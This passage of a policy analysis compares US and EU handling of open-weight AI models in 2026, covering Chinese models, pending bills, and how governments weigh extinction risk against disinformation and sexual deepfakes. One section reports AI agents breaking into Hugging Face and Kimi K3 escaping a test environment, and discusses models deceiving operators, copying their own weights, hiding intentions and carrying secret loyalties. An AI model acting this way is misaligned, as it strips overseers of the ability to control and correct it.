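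The framework neither restricts nor approves Chinese models, but the reports also left different impressions on this point. Its exemption for open models could be read as approval of K3 and Qwen, which are open, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought that it could give Chinese open-source companies a boost. But the framework depends on American developers volunteering their models, and Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that officials were still negotiating restrictions on Chinese models separately.

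The government asks American companies to let it test the hacking abilities of their closed models. Because of the exemption, an equally capable open model may not be tested at all, even though users can remove its safeguards. The White House may consider this acceptable as long as open models are worse at hacking than closed ones. Kyle Chan of Brookings offered another explanation, that the administration seems to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than competition from Chinese models.

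### Limits on using Chinese models

The government has placed its strictest restrictions on its own computers. On 24 July, during the dispute over K3, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and other companies' tools built on DeepSeek, and to remove them from their systems. It did not make the order public until 19 October. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems.

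Homeland Security objected mainly to DeepSeek's own service, which stores data on servers in China, and to flaws in its iPhone app. An agency avoids both problems by running the published weights on its own machines. According to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, the department also worried that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, a concern that would apply to a downloaded copy. The order did not cover other Chinese developers. In September, a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

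The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, introduced in the House on 27 August, would not restrict American open models or foreign models. It would direct the Commerce Department to identify barriers to the adoption of American open models and work with companies to remove them. The department would also assess foreign adversaries' models for risks such as data loss, censorship and help with biological weapons, and publish a comparison of their cost, use and performance with those of American models. According to Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), the Colorado Republican who wrote the bill, only models that Americans develop and release would qualify for support. It would be difficult to decide whether an American product fine-tuned from Kimi qualifies. A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September, but PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* shows it still in committee.

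On 20 November, two Republican committee chairmen published a report on why American companies use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China had spent seven months examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that companies chose Chinese models for their price, adaptability and near-frontier performance, and that no American open model matched them at a comparable price. The chairmen compared the growing use of Chinese models with the spread of Huawei equipment, but expected the models to be harder to trace because companies can adapt and rename them.

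The chairmen also cited break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are a reason to worry about Chinese releases, but forbidding American companies to use DeepSeek would not have prevented them.

According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. It also called for a national programme to build American open models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* says the programme would include public computing power and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. In other words, the chairmen want American developers to distil closed American models with permission. That would require the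 cooperation of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have little commercial reason to help build cheaper rivals. Cursor, whose Composer 2 model is based on Kimi K2.5, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models.

In November the Treasury and the White House science office also discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. A Reuters report in the Hindustan Times, citing three people familiar with the proposal, described it as an attempt to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb, one of the companies the proposal would cover, said its AI ran overwhelmingly on American models and that it used its few Chinese models only through approved American hosts.

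A disclosure rule would do nothing about criminals or American releases. It might embarrass a consumer brand into changing suppliers, but only if the company knows which models it uses. A business that bought Cursor's tool might not realise it was built on a Kimi model. The House report therefore proposes an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. Without one, careful companies would disclose more than careless ones, giving customers a misleading picture of who relied on Chinese AI.

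### The new majority in Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Open-Source AI Leadership Act and the distillation bills will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The annual defence bill in December is a last chance to pass their provisions, and lawmakers have circulated possible additions to it that include parts of the Senate distillation bill.

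The main proposal on American releases is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It would also give CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Accompanying proposals would override state frontier laws, including California's and New York's. In late November, Obernolte still hoped to get AI legislation through the House before his party lost control, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

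Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states with stricter laws could keep regulating open releases. Leading Democrats also want more than voluntary testing. In July, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called for mandatory safety tests of the most advanced models. If such a requirement covered open models, it would probably slow their release by American companies more than any earlier federal measure.

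Trump can still veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Their majority gives them more immediate power over investigations, because committee chairs decide which officials and companies to question. Garbarino and Moolenaar, who wrote the November report, lose their chairmanships. Democrats have so far talked more about Nvidia's chip sales to China and AI companies' safety incidents than about open models. Pressure on Chinese developers may still continue, since the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

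## How do governments weigh extinction risk against harms such as disinformation?

Government tests of open models concentrate on hacking and biology. Politicians also worry about the possibility that AI could escape human control and kill everyone, and about harms people already suffer, such as false news and faked sexual images. Open release affects all of these risks, but a rule designed to prevent extinction would do little about fake images, and vice versa.

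### Losing control of a published model

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't mention open models. They matter to this risk mostly because their developers can't shut them down after something goes wrong, since the weights are on other people's computers from the start. If a company finds that its closed model deceives its operators, it can switch off the servers, and the model can keep running only if it has already copied its own weights out of the company's computers.

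Two incidents in 2026 show the difference on a small scale. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on a model that OpenAI controlled and could change or stop using. In August, Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The researcher who reported the escape called K3 "very good at following a goal by any means necessary". Neither incident came close to threatening humanity. A tester can shut down one copy of K3, but Moonshot, its developer, cannot correct the other copies.

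Open release could also add to the risk by making the race between developers closer, as Bostrom argued. For now, people who download a model mostly cannot build a better one, but that could change as models become good at AI research. Publishing a model with that ability would simultaneously speed up research at every laboratory with enough chips, leaving the leader less time for safety work. It would also help safety researchers outside the big companies.

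Few people campaign against open models because of extinction risk. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who worries about extinction, writes that most AI safety organisations are quietly neutral, and that a few support policies that would incidentally rule out open models. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody should own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Kimi K3, an open model, needs at least eight newer chips. In Congress, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, supports an AI Kill Switch Act on the principle that people "must be able to turn off all AI models and agents", as quoted in CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*. No publisher of an open model could meet that standard if it were taken literally.

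Alexander also gives the main argument that open models add little to this risk. Closed models are about six months ahead, so if they are dangerous, they will probably cause trouble first. If companies have learned to control them, they have six months to warn everyone and prepare, with help from stronger AI. By this reasoning, open release matters most if the companies solve the problem but other people run models without the solution. This argument is weaker if open models catch up or if six months is too short.

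### The danger of a few owners

Opponents reply that keeping powerful AI closed creates a different catastrophe, in which a few companies or officials control it and nobody can remove them. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, made this argument against licensing models in a 2023 essay. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and many others signed a Mozilla statement that called faith in tight proprietary control "naive at best, dangerous at worst". LeCun thinks the extinction warnings are badly exaggerated, and Meta was then the leading American publisher of open models. Alexander takes the warnings seriously but also sees merit in the argument about control, comparing people who own their AI to independent farmers and people who depend on a company's AI to serfs.

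*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes how this could happen. A leader normally needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do their work might obey one person, have a secret loyalty built in during training, or be available only to a small group. Open release clearly helps with the last problem, because it gives everyone a similar tool. It also lets outsiders search the weights for secret loyalties, although current methods would probably miss a well-hidden one.

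Publishing a model's weights only partly protects against concentrated power, because people also need chips to run it. If a model needs 64 chips, most people depend on a cloud company, and a government with many data centres gains more from the download than its citizens do. The protection is strongest when good models are small enough for ordinary organisations to run. Amodei shares the worry about power and calls advanced AI potentially "the ultimate tool of autocracy", but his remedies are limits on government use and mandatory outside tests. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency* reports that a government could block a model that failed the tests, and lists hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, but not disinformation, as the areas they would cover.

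### Disinformation in elections

Countries with about half the world's population held national elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum's survey of experts ranked false information as the most serious global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI.

Effective AI fakes were less common in recent elections than predicted. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at Britain's Alan Turing Institute examined 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024, and by May 2024 had found signs of AI-enabled interference in 19. It found no clear evidence that results differed from what polls had predicted. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during 2024's major elections. In a study for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan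 reviewed 78 known uses of AI in elections and found no deceptive intent in half of them. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

All these studies count only the fakes that somebody noticed, and none can measure how many voters changed their minds. Meta also had an interest in reporting a low number. But the studies' findings are consistent, and a large effect on election results would have been hard to miss.

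Experiments on persuasion are less reassuring. In a *Nature* study before the 2024 American election, more than 2,000 voters talked to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the measured effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. The Trump bot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing it in how to argue raised it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

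Participants in such experiments agree to sit through a political conversation, usually for pay. A campaign or foreign government has to get strangers to do so of their own accord, and the studies do not measure how often that would work.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a small open Llama model with 8 billion weights became about as persuasive as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o once they had trained it to persuade. A Russian-linked network of fake news sites, which the security company Recorded Future calls CopyCop, used OpenAI's models at first. In 2025 Recorded Future found it running uncensored versions of Llama 3 on its own machines, and counted at least 200 new sites since March. The switch makes the network harder to stop, because it no longer depends on a company that could close its account, but it doesn't show that anyone believed the articles.

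Closed services can also fail to prevent fakes. In the best-known American case of 2024, New Hampshire Democrats received a phone message in a clone of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. Analysts traced the voice to ElevenLabs, a closed service. Overall, the evidence from 2024 suggests that open models made little difference to elections.

It is too early to say the same with confidence about the American midterms of November 2026, since the main studies of 2024 took months to publish. But AI was plainly a campaign issue. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to Lau and colleagues. The question covered both fears about AI and complaints about electricity bills and water, so the result gives little indication of how many voters were thinking of extinction or deepfakes.

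### Sexual images made without consent

The evidence against open models is much stronger for sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of open-model risks and found only the one on child abuse images complete. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets such images removed, found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one hidden forum in a single month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 and judged that nearly 3,000 broke British law. Offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where no company would notice.

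Adults are targets too. Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable versions of open image models adapted to imitate a particular person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% imitated identifiable women. Making one took about 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a good home computer. Many of the versions carried labels or terms that pointed to sexual use, though some users may have wanted only harmless portraits.

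Closed models do this too when their owners allow it. In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, made millions of sexual images of people without their consent, including some minors, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X could change Grok for everyone at once. But when Runway, one of the companies behind the open image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted it from Hugging Face in August 2024, other people's copies remained available. Pressure on hosts can still make such models harder to find, though it can't erase them. In 2025, Civitai, the largest site for sharing adapted image models, stopped hosting models that imitate real people under pressure from payment companies.

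### What European leaders have put first

In the *2023 State of the Union Address*, delivered in September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2023) treated disinformation and extinction as separate problems. She listed disinformation among the harms of the internet and credited the EU's Digital Services Act with making it safer. On AI, she warned of "very real threats" and read out the extinction statement. She called for adopting the AI Act quickly and creating an international scientific panel like the one on climate change.

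The laws and codes that followed are broader than the speech. The AI Act's explanatory text on systemic risk mentions both the loss of human control and "the facilitation of disinformation". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
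- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the large-scale distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion or deception.

An earlier draft had also made assessing large-scale discrimination compulsory, but the drafters moved it to an optional list in spring 2025, despite protests from civil-society groups. The four compulsory risks apply equally to open models above the threshold. The harmful manipulation category fits a persuasive chatbot aimed at a whole population better than a fake article, which a model far below the threshold can write.

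The EU leaves most disinformation to the Digital Services Act, which regulates the online services where people see it. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The law doesn't ban false statements as such. It applies to a faked video on TikTok whether its maker used an open model, a closed one or ordinary editing software.

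Since August 2026 the AI Act has also required anyone who uses AI professionally to disclose deepfakes they make with it, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* (2026) lists misinformation, impersonation and fraud among the reasons for these duties, which also cover open-source systems. Honest publishers will comply, but a foreign propagandist running Llama at home has no reason to.

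On 2 December 2026, "nudification" joined the short list of AI practices that the EU forbids outright. The ban covers selling, supplying or using AI systems that produce child abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The EU thus applies its heaviest AI fines, up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, to a harm that already has many victims. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on models with systemic risk is less than half as large.

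The ban followed the outcry over Grok. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped write it, told Entrevue that he wanted to "tackle the technology behind it" instead of reprimanding platforms. *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*, from Attack of the Fanboy, reports that Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority reads the ban more narrowly, as a rule about a system's purpose and use. This matters for open models because, on her reading, a general image model stays legal even if someone builds an illegal undressing app on it. The ban also applies to services without adequate protection against such misuse, so someone will have to decide whether a filter that any user can delete is adequate. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

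Enforcement began slowly. Nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still reachable on the ban's first day, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators the AI Act requires. The Commission meanwhile used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

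### What American leaders have put first

Kamala Harris, then vice president, gave the fullest American statement in London in November 2023, the day before she joined Britain's AI safety summit. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she agreed that AI-made biological weapons and huge cyberattacks could endanger humanity's existence and required global action. She asked whether it was also "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with faked explicit photographs, or for democracy when people could not tell fact from fiction. She wanted AI safety to cover the "full spectrum" of risk. She did not rank one end of it above the other, and she did not mention open models.

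Her successor, JD Vance, rejected that framing. He opened his speech at a Paris summit in February 2025 by saying he had not come "to talk about AI safety" but about opportunity (*JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He added that safety concerns would not all "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). Vance worried about propaganda from hostile states, but he saw government action against disinformation as a danger in itself. He promised that nobody would turn American AI into "a tool for authoritarian censorship" (TheWrap, *JD Vance Says AI Will Never Replace Humans*).

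The Action Plan of July 2025, copied in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), directed the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk. It also told CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The administration thus still treated disinformation as a risk when it was foreign. In his August 2026 letter, Khanna wrote that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing the results of those tests, and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for disinformation.

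The administration has not treated sexual images as a question of free speech. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which the House had passed by 409 votes to 2. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. It places no duty on the developer of the model used to make them.

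Trump's remarks on extinction varied within weeks in autumn 2026. In Ireland on 13 September he said AI would do far more good than harm and that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that the next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. Within the month he and the heads of AI companies had signed an accord on internal and external reviews, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that in November he said the risks could be managed and signalled that he was open to guardrails.

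On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". News reports differ on what he said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing any "robust" regulation, and Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist" regulation. The first wording would rule out strict American laws, while the second would rule out only international ones.

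Members of Congress have become more concerned about controlling AI. In November, a bipartisan House group formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess incidents in which AI systems malfunction. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Trahan is adding rules to her FRONTIER Act that would require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

### Weighing a small chance of extinction against frequent harm

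People who put extinction first usually argue from the size of the loss. Suppose a ban on publishing the strongest models would lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. With about 8 billion people alive, the ban would save 80,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. That is far more than any plausible estimate of deaths from election deepfakes.

The weak point is the assumption that a ban would lower the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert on AI put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers found a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Neither measured how much of the danger comes from open release. A ban might also make a permanent seizure of power more likely. For someone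 who considers that as bad as extinction, and thinks the ban raises its probability by the same one in 100,000, the two effects cancel out. The size of the stakes can't settle the question while people disagree about whether openness makes catastrophe more or less likely.

When a harm is frequent, a government can learn from experience. It can count fake images, try a rule and change it. Alexander argues that a superintelligent AI would give no warning, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready, so he supports acting early against that danger and waiting to act on most misuse. The incidents of 2026 partly weaken his argument, because less capable models are already escaping from tests where people can see them. A government may therefore get some warning, provided that developers report such incidents or, for an open model, that whoever is running it does.

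The harms also involve different models, which makes a single rule on publishing a poor tool for all of them.

| Concern | Models that matter | Would a limit on publishing frontier models help? | Where else governments can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The few most capable | Yes, if foreign developers also observe it | Testing before release, access to chips |
| Disinformation | Small ones are good enough | Very little | Platforms, advertising, election law |
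| Sexual images | Image models that run on a home computer | No | Apps, model-sharing sites, payment companies, criminal law |

Models that can produce disinformation can take far less computation to train than those that raise fears of extinction. The first version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, took about 150,000 chip-hours, or roughly 5 × 10^22 calculations. That is half the level at which the European Commission usually treats a model as general-purpose, and about 1/200 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A threshold low enough to include Stable Diffusion would also cover thousands of harmless models. So neither the harm from fake images, however serious, nor the absence of an election disaster in 2024 is a good basis for deciding whether to restrict a future model like Kimi K3.

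### Does one concern crowd out the other?

Researchers who study bias and other present harms have long complained that talk of extinction distracts governments. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument in 2023 in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The journal *Nature* made a similar complaint in an editorial that June.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. They became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater concern. The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a headline. Unlike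 survey respondents, a minister with one bill to pass or one budget to spend may have to choose which risks to address.

In the United States, the Biden administration took up both extinction risk and misinformation, and the Trump administration at first played down both. Extinction risk returned to the debate in 2026, after the hacking incidents, but misinformation stayed out of federal policy for reasons related to free speech. Britain narrowed its focus more clearly. When it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

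In Brussels, a staff shortage is the most likely reason that work on some AI risks would crowd out work on others. The AI Office has to examine frontier models for loss-of-control risks, follow up on missing summaries of training data and now help enforce the nudification ban. It was already short of qualified people before the ban began.

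## Why does the debate differ between the United States and the European Union?

European law and American federal policy differ most over the strongest open models. The table shows where each stood in early December 2026.

| | United States (federal) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | None on publishing models; presidential orders and voluntary tests | The AI Act, with fines |
| Most capable open models | Outside the August 2026 testing framework | Same safety duties as closed models |
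| Chinese models | No general ban; civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek | No ban; same duties as any other model |
| Main fear | Dependence on China | Dependence on both China and the United States |
| Main advocates | Nvidia and Microsoft for openness; Anthropic for mandatory tests; Republican committee chairmen for limits on Chinese models | Mistral and the French AI council for openness; the Commission for safety duties |

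In the EU, an open licence exempts developers from some paperwork unless their model has systemic risk. The American framework does nearly the opposite. If an American company trained two equally capable frontier models and published the weights of only one, it would have the same safety duties for both in the EU, while the White House would ask to see only the closed one.

The exemption from US frontier model review reportedly covers both American companies' open models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*) and Chinese ones (The Straits Times, *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). People familiar with the framework told CNN that the exclusion applies "at least for now" (*Open vs. closed*, 2026). Since the tests are voluntary, few Chinese developers would have taken part anyway.

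### Position in the market

The American and European rules on open models are closer to the reverse of what each government would choose if it were simply protecting its own industry. The United States has the leading closed laboratories, so it would restrict the open models that undercut OpenAI and Anthropic. Europe mostly uses models made in other countries, so it would welcome open models as a cheap alternative.

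The debate differs partly because the EU settled its rules in 2023, when the models above its threshold were closed American ones, so strict duties for those models did not burden European developers. American industry is also divided, because the companies that sell chips and cloud computing want open models to spread. Market position is therefore a better explanation for the lobbying than for the law.

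The EU's rule may now burden European developers more. In October 2026 Mistral released Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, and presented it as the strongest built outside China, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). If its training took more than 10^25 calculations, Mistral now has the kind of duties it argued against in 2023.

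Mistral also has trouble keeping European customers. Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that promotes its independence from foreign technology companies, replaced ChatGPT with Mistral in mid-2026. In October its founder, Christian Kroll, said it would leave Mistral for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, which cost half as much and performed better. According to Xataka's *Un motor de búsqueda alemán ha rechazado a Mistral*, he also complained that Mistral's models were a year behind, its servers were overloaded, France's reliance on nuclear power did not suit Ecosia's climate goals, and Mistral depended on foreign investors such as Nvidia. Mistral's chief scientist invited Ecosia to try the company's new model, released on the day of the interview. Some analysts put it about six months behind the frontier.

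Kroll later said that Ecosia was choosing open models, not Chinese ones. Large 4 is open too, so price and quality probably also mattered. Ecosia may use Melious, a German company that offers more than 60 open models and runs them through European providers. If it does, the Chinese weights would run on European computers, which no foreign government could switch off. Ecosia is only one customer and may not represent the whole market, but its choice shows that a restriction on Chinese models would hurt some European companies.

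### Which dependence each side fears

In Washington, the main fear is China. The November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China compares Chinese AI models with DJI's cheap drones, which police departments, farmers and power companies had widely adopted before the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025. It also cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which would make it hard for users to leave.

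The chairmen propose an American alternative. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026), they were already asking in July whether American companies had to choose between "expensive or restricted" domestic models and cheap Chinese ones. A government that wants more American open models has a reason not to burden them with tests. This explains the August exemption better than the closed laboratories' position does, since those laboratories gained nothing from it.

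The same aim appears in the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from a Berlin think tank, notes that no participating group of companies may include Chinese open-weight models. The Commerce Department may let a foreign "national champion" supply the models in its own country, so the French company Mistral could in principle be part of an American package sold in France.

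The EU worries about both powers. Aldane's *European Commission tables tech sovereignty package for AI, cloud and opensource* reports that the Commission had presented measures on chips, AI, cloud computing and open source by 9 June 2026. Three days later, the American order on Claude Fable 5 cut Europeans off from the model overnight. Europe's sovereignty policy therefore predates the order, but the order gave the policy's supporters a clear example.

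The Commission warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and urged faster action to reduce dependence, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). French politicians from Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left to Jordan Bardella on the far right called for independence. Gabriel Attal, leader of the centrist Renaissance party, likened Anthropic to the Strait of Hormuz, according to Mediafax's *„Războiul IA a început deja*.

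At the G7 summit that week, President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, this would hurt European users and the American companies that sell to them. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, citing TechCrunch, reports that the leaders discussed guaranteed access for "trusted partners". Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that the models could be dangerous, but called its response "strictly nationalist" and wanted better regulation to keep advanced models away from authoritarian regimes and people who threaten cybersecurity (Boursorama's *Du G7 à VivaTech, la souveraineté numérique au coeur des débats*).

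A trusted-partner scheme could meet both of Macron's demands if the models are closed. The demands conflict if the models are open, because Washington cannot switch off an open model, but nobody can keep it from an authoritarian regime either.

The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, argues more strongly for openness. It warns that governments are coming to treat such cut-offs as normal. It also warns that talk of "existential risk" serves to justify locking down the best models, which limits competition and makes independent audits harder. The Council wants Europe to build its own computing power and frontier research, attract engineers from abroad and create a real European market.

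The council had good reason to warn about cut-offs, since one had just happened. Its claim that the episode threatened open-source AI looks weaker, because the order covered two closed models, and within two months the White House had left open models out of its tests. The order also followed a report about hacking, so it is a poor example of a restriction driven by fears of extinction.

Open weights have made it easier for European agencies to test AI models. In October the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, confirmed that they were testing Chinese models. The Joint Research Centre is comparing them with American and European models on its own secure computers, and Stanciuc reports that it did not ask the developers for special access. However, ENISA needed permission to test the strongest closed American models. According to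 Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*, OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch, but ENISA got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 only in September, five months after Anthropic first announced a model of that kind.

The research centre's tests are not an approval process. A Commission official said safety and security were not their main focus, and the Commission does not plan to use the Chinese models in its daily work. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing Politico, reports that the centre is also looking at possible scientific uses.

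Some Europeans think the fear of depending on America is overdone. *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, by Grimm and a colleague, argues that Europe has done well out of depending on American software such as Google's, and that the more Europeans buy American models, the more a cut-off would cost American companies. It also argues that a European rival would be a poor bet, since Meta is spending $125 billion on chips this year and still failing to catch up, and Mistral's reported revenue is less than 1% of Anthropic's. A commenter replied that the sovereignty movement wants Europe to own some of the technology, even if it is some way behind, and does not hope to beat the Americans.

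Much of this disagreement depends on how likely a longer cut-off is and how much a weaker model would hurt. Grimm thinks it would hurt a lot, because a slightly better model can earn far more in fields such as finance and law. A cheaper model was good enough for Ecosia's search engine. GPPi says European governments must choose between supporting their own providers, which costs more and means a lag for now, and buying the best foreign technology, which leaves them open to pressure.

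Commission President Ursula von der Leyen leans towards the first. On 30 November she said relying on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others", though she conceded that Europe might be behind on frontier models (Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*).

### Rules in advance or pressure case by case

The EU treats a model much as it treats other products. It publishes the duties and the threshold beforehand and applies them to every company that sells in Europe. The Commission's information requests of August 2026 came with instructions on how outside evaluators should work, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. But the EU is slow, and its new centre for testing models' hacking abilities will not open until 2027, according to The Brussels Times'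 *EU action plan targets AI misuse*.

The US government mostly uses trade powers and direct pressure on individual companies. It could stop Fable within a day, which the EU could hardly have done, but no developer could have known beforehand what would trigger such an order. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) accepts that it can be reasonable for governments to review powerful models before release. She objects that the August framework has no published criteria, and that developers probably cooperate because resisting would be worse for them.

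American secrecy is recent, though. De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for chips. The Biden administration also published its threshold of 10^26 calculations. The present administration avoids formal rules. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argues that regulation would stifle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. He exaggerates, but the EU's computing threshold has become outdated.

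American trade rules may also be slowing Chinese open models without restricting their publication. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large-scale Chinese use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing people familiar with the companies, reports that losing all such access could lengthen the time between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year or more, delaying Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027. Z.ai's next flagship model is already late, partly because American laboratories have become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe, but the American rule may also apply there if the data centres use American chips.

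Different legal approaches explain why the EU has a statute and the United States has an unpublished framework, but not why the framework omits open models, since officials could have asked for open models as easily as closed ones. The wish to compete with China better explains the omission.

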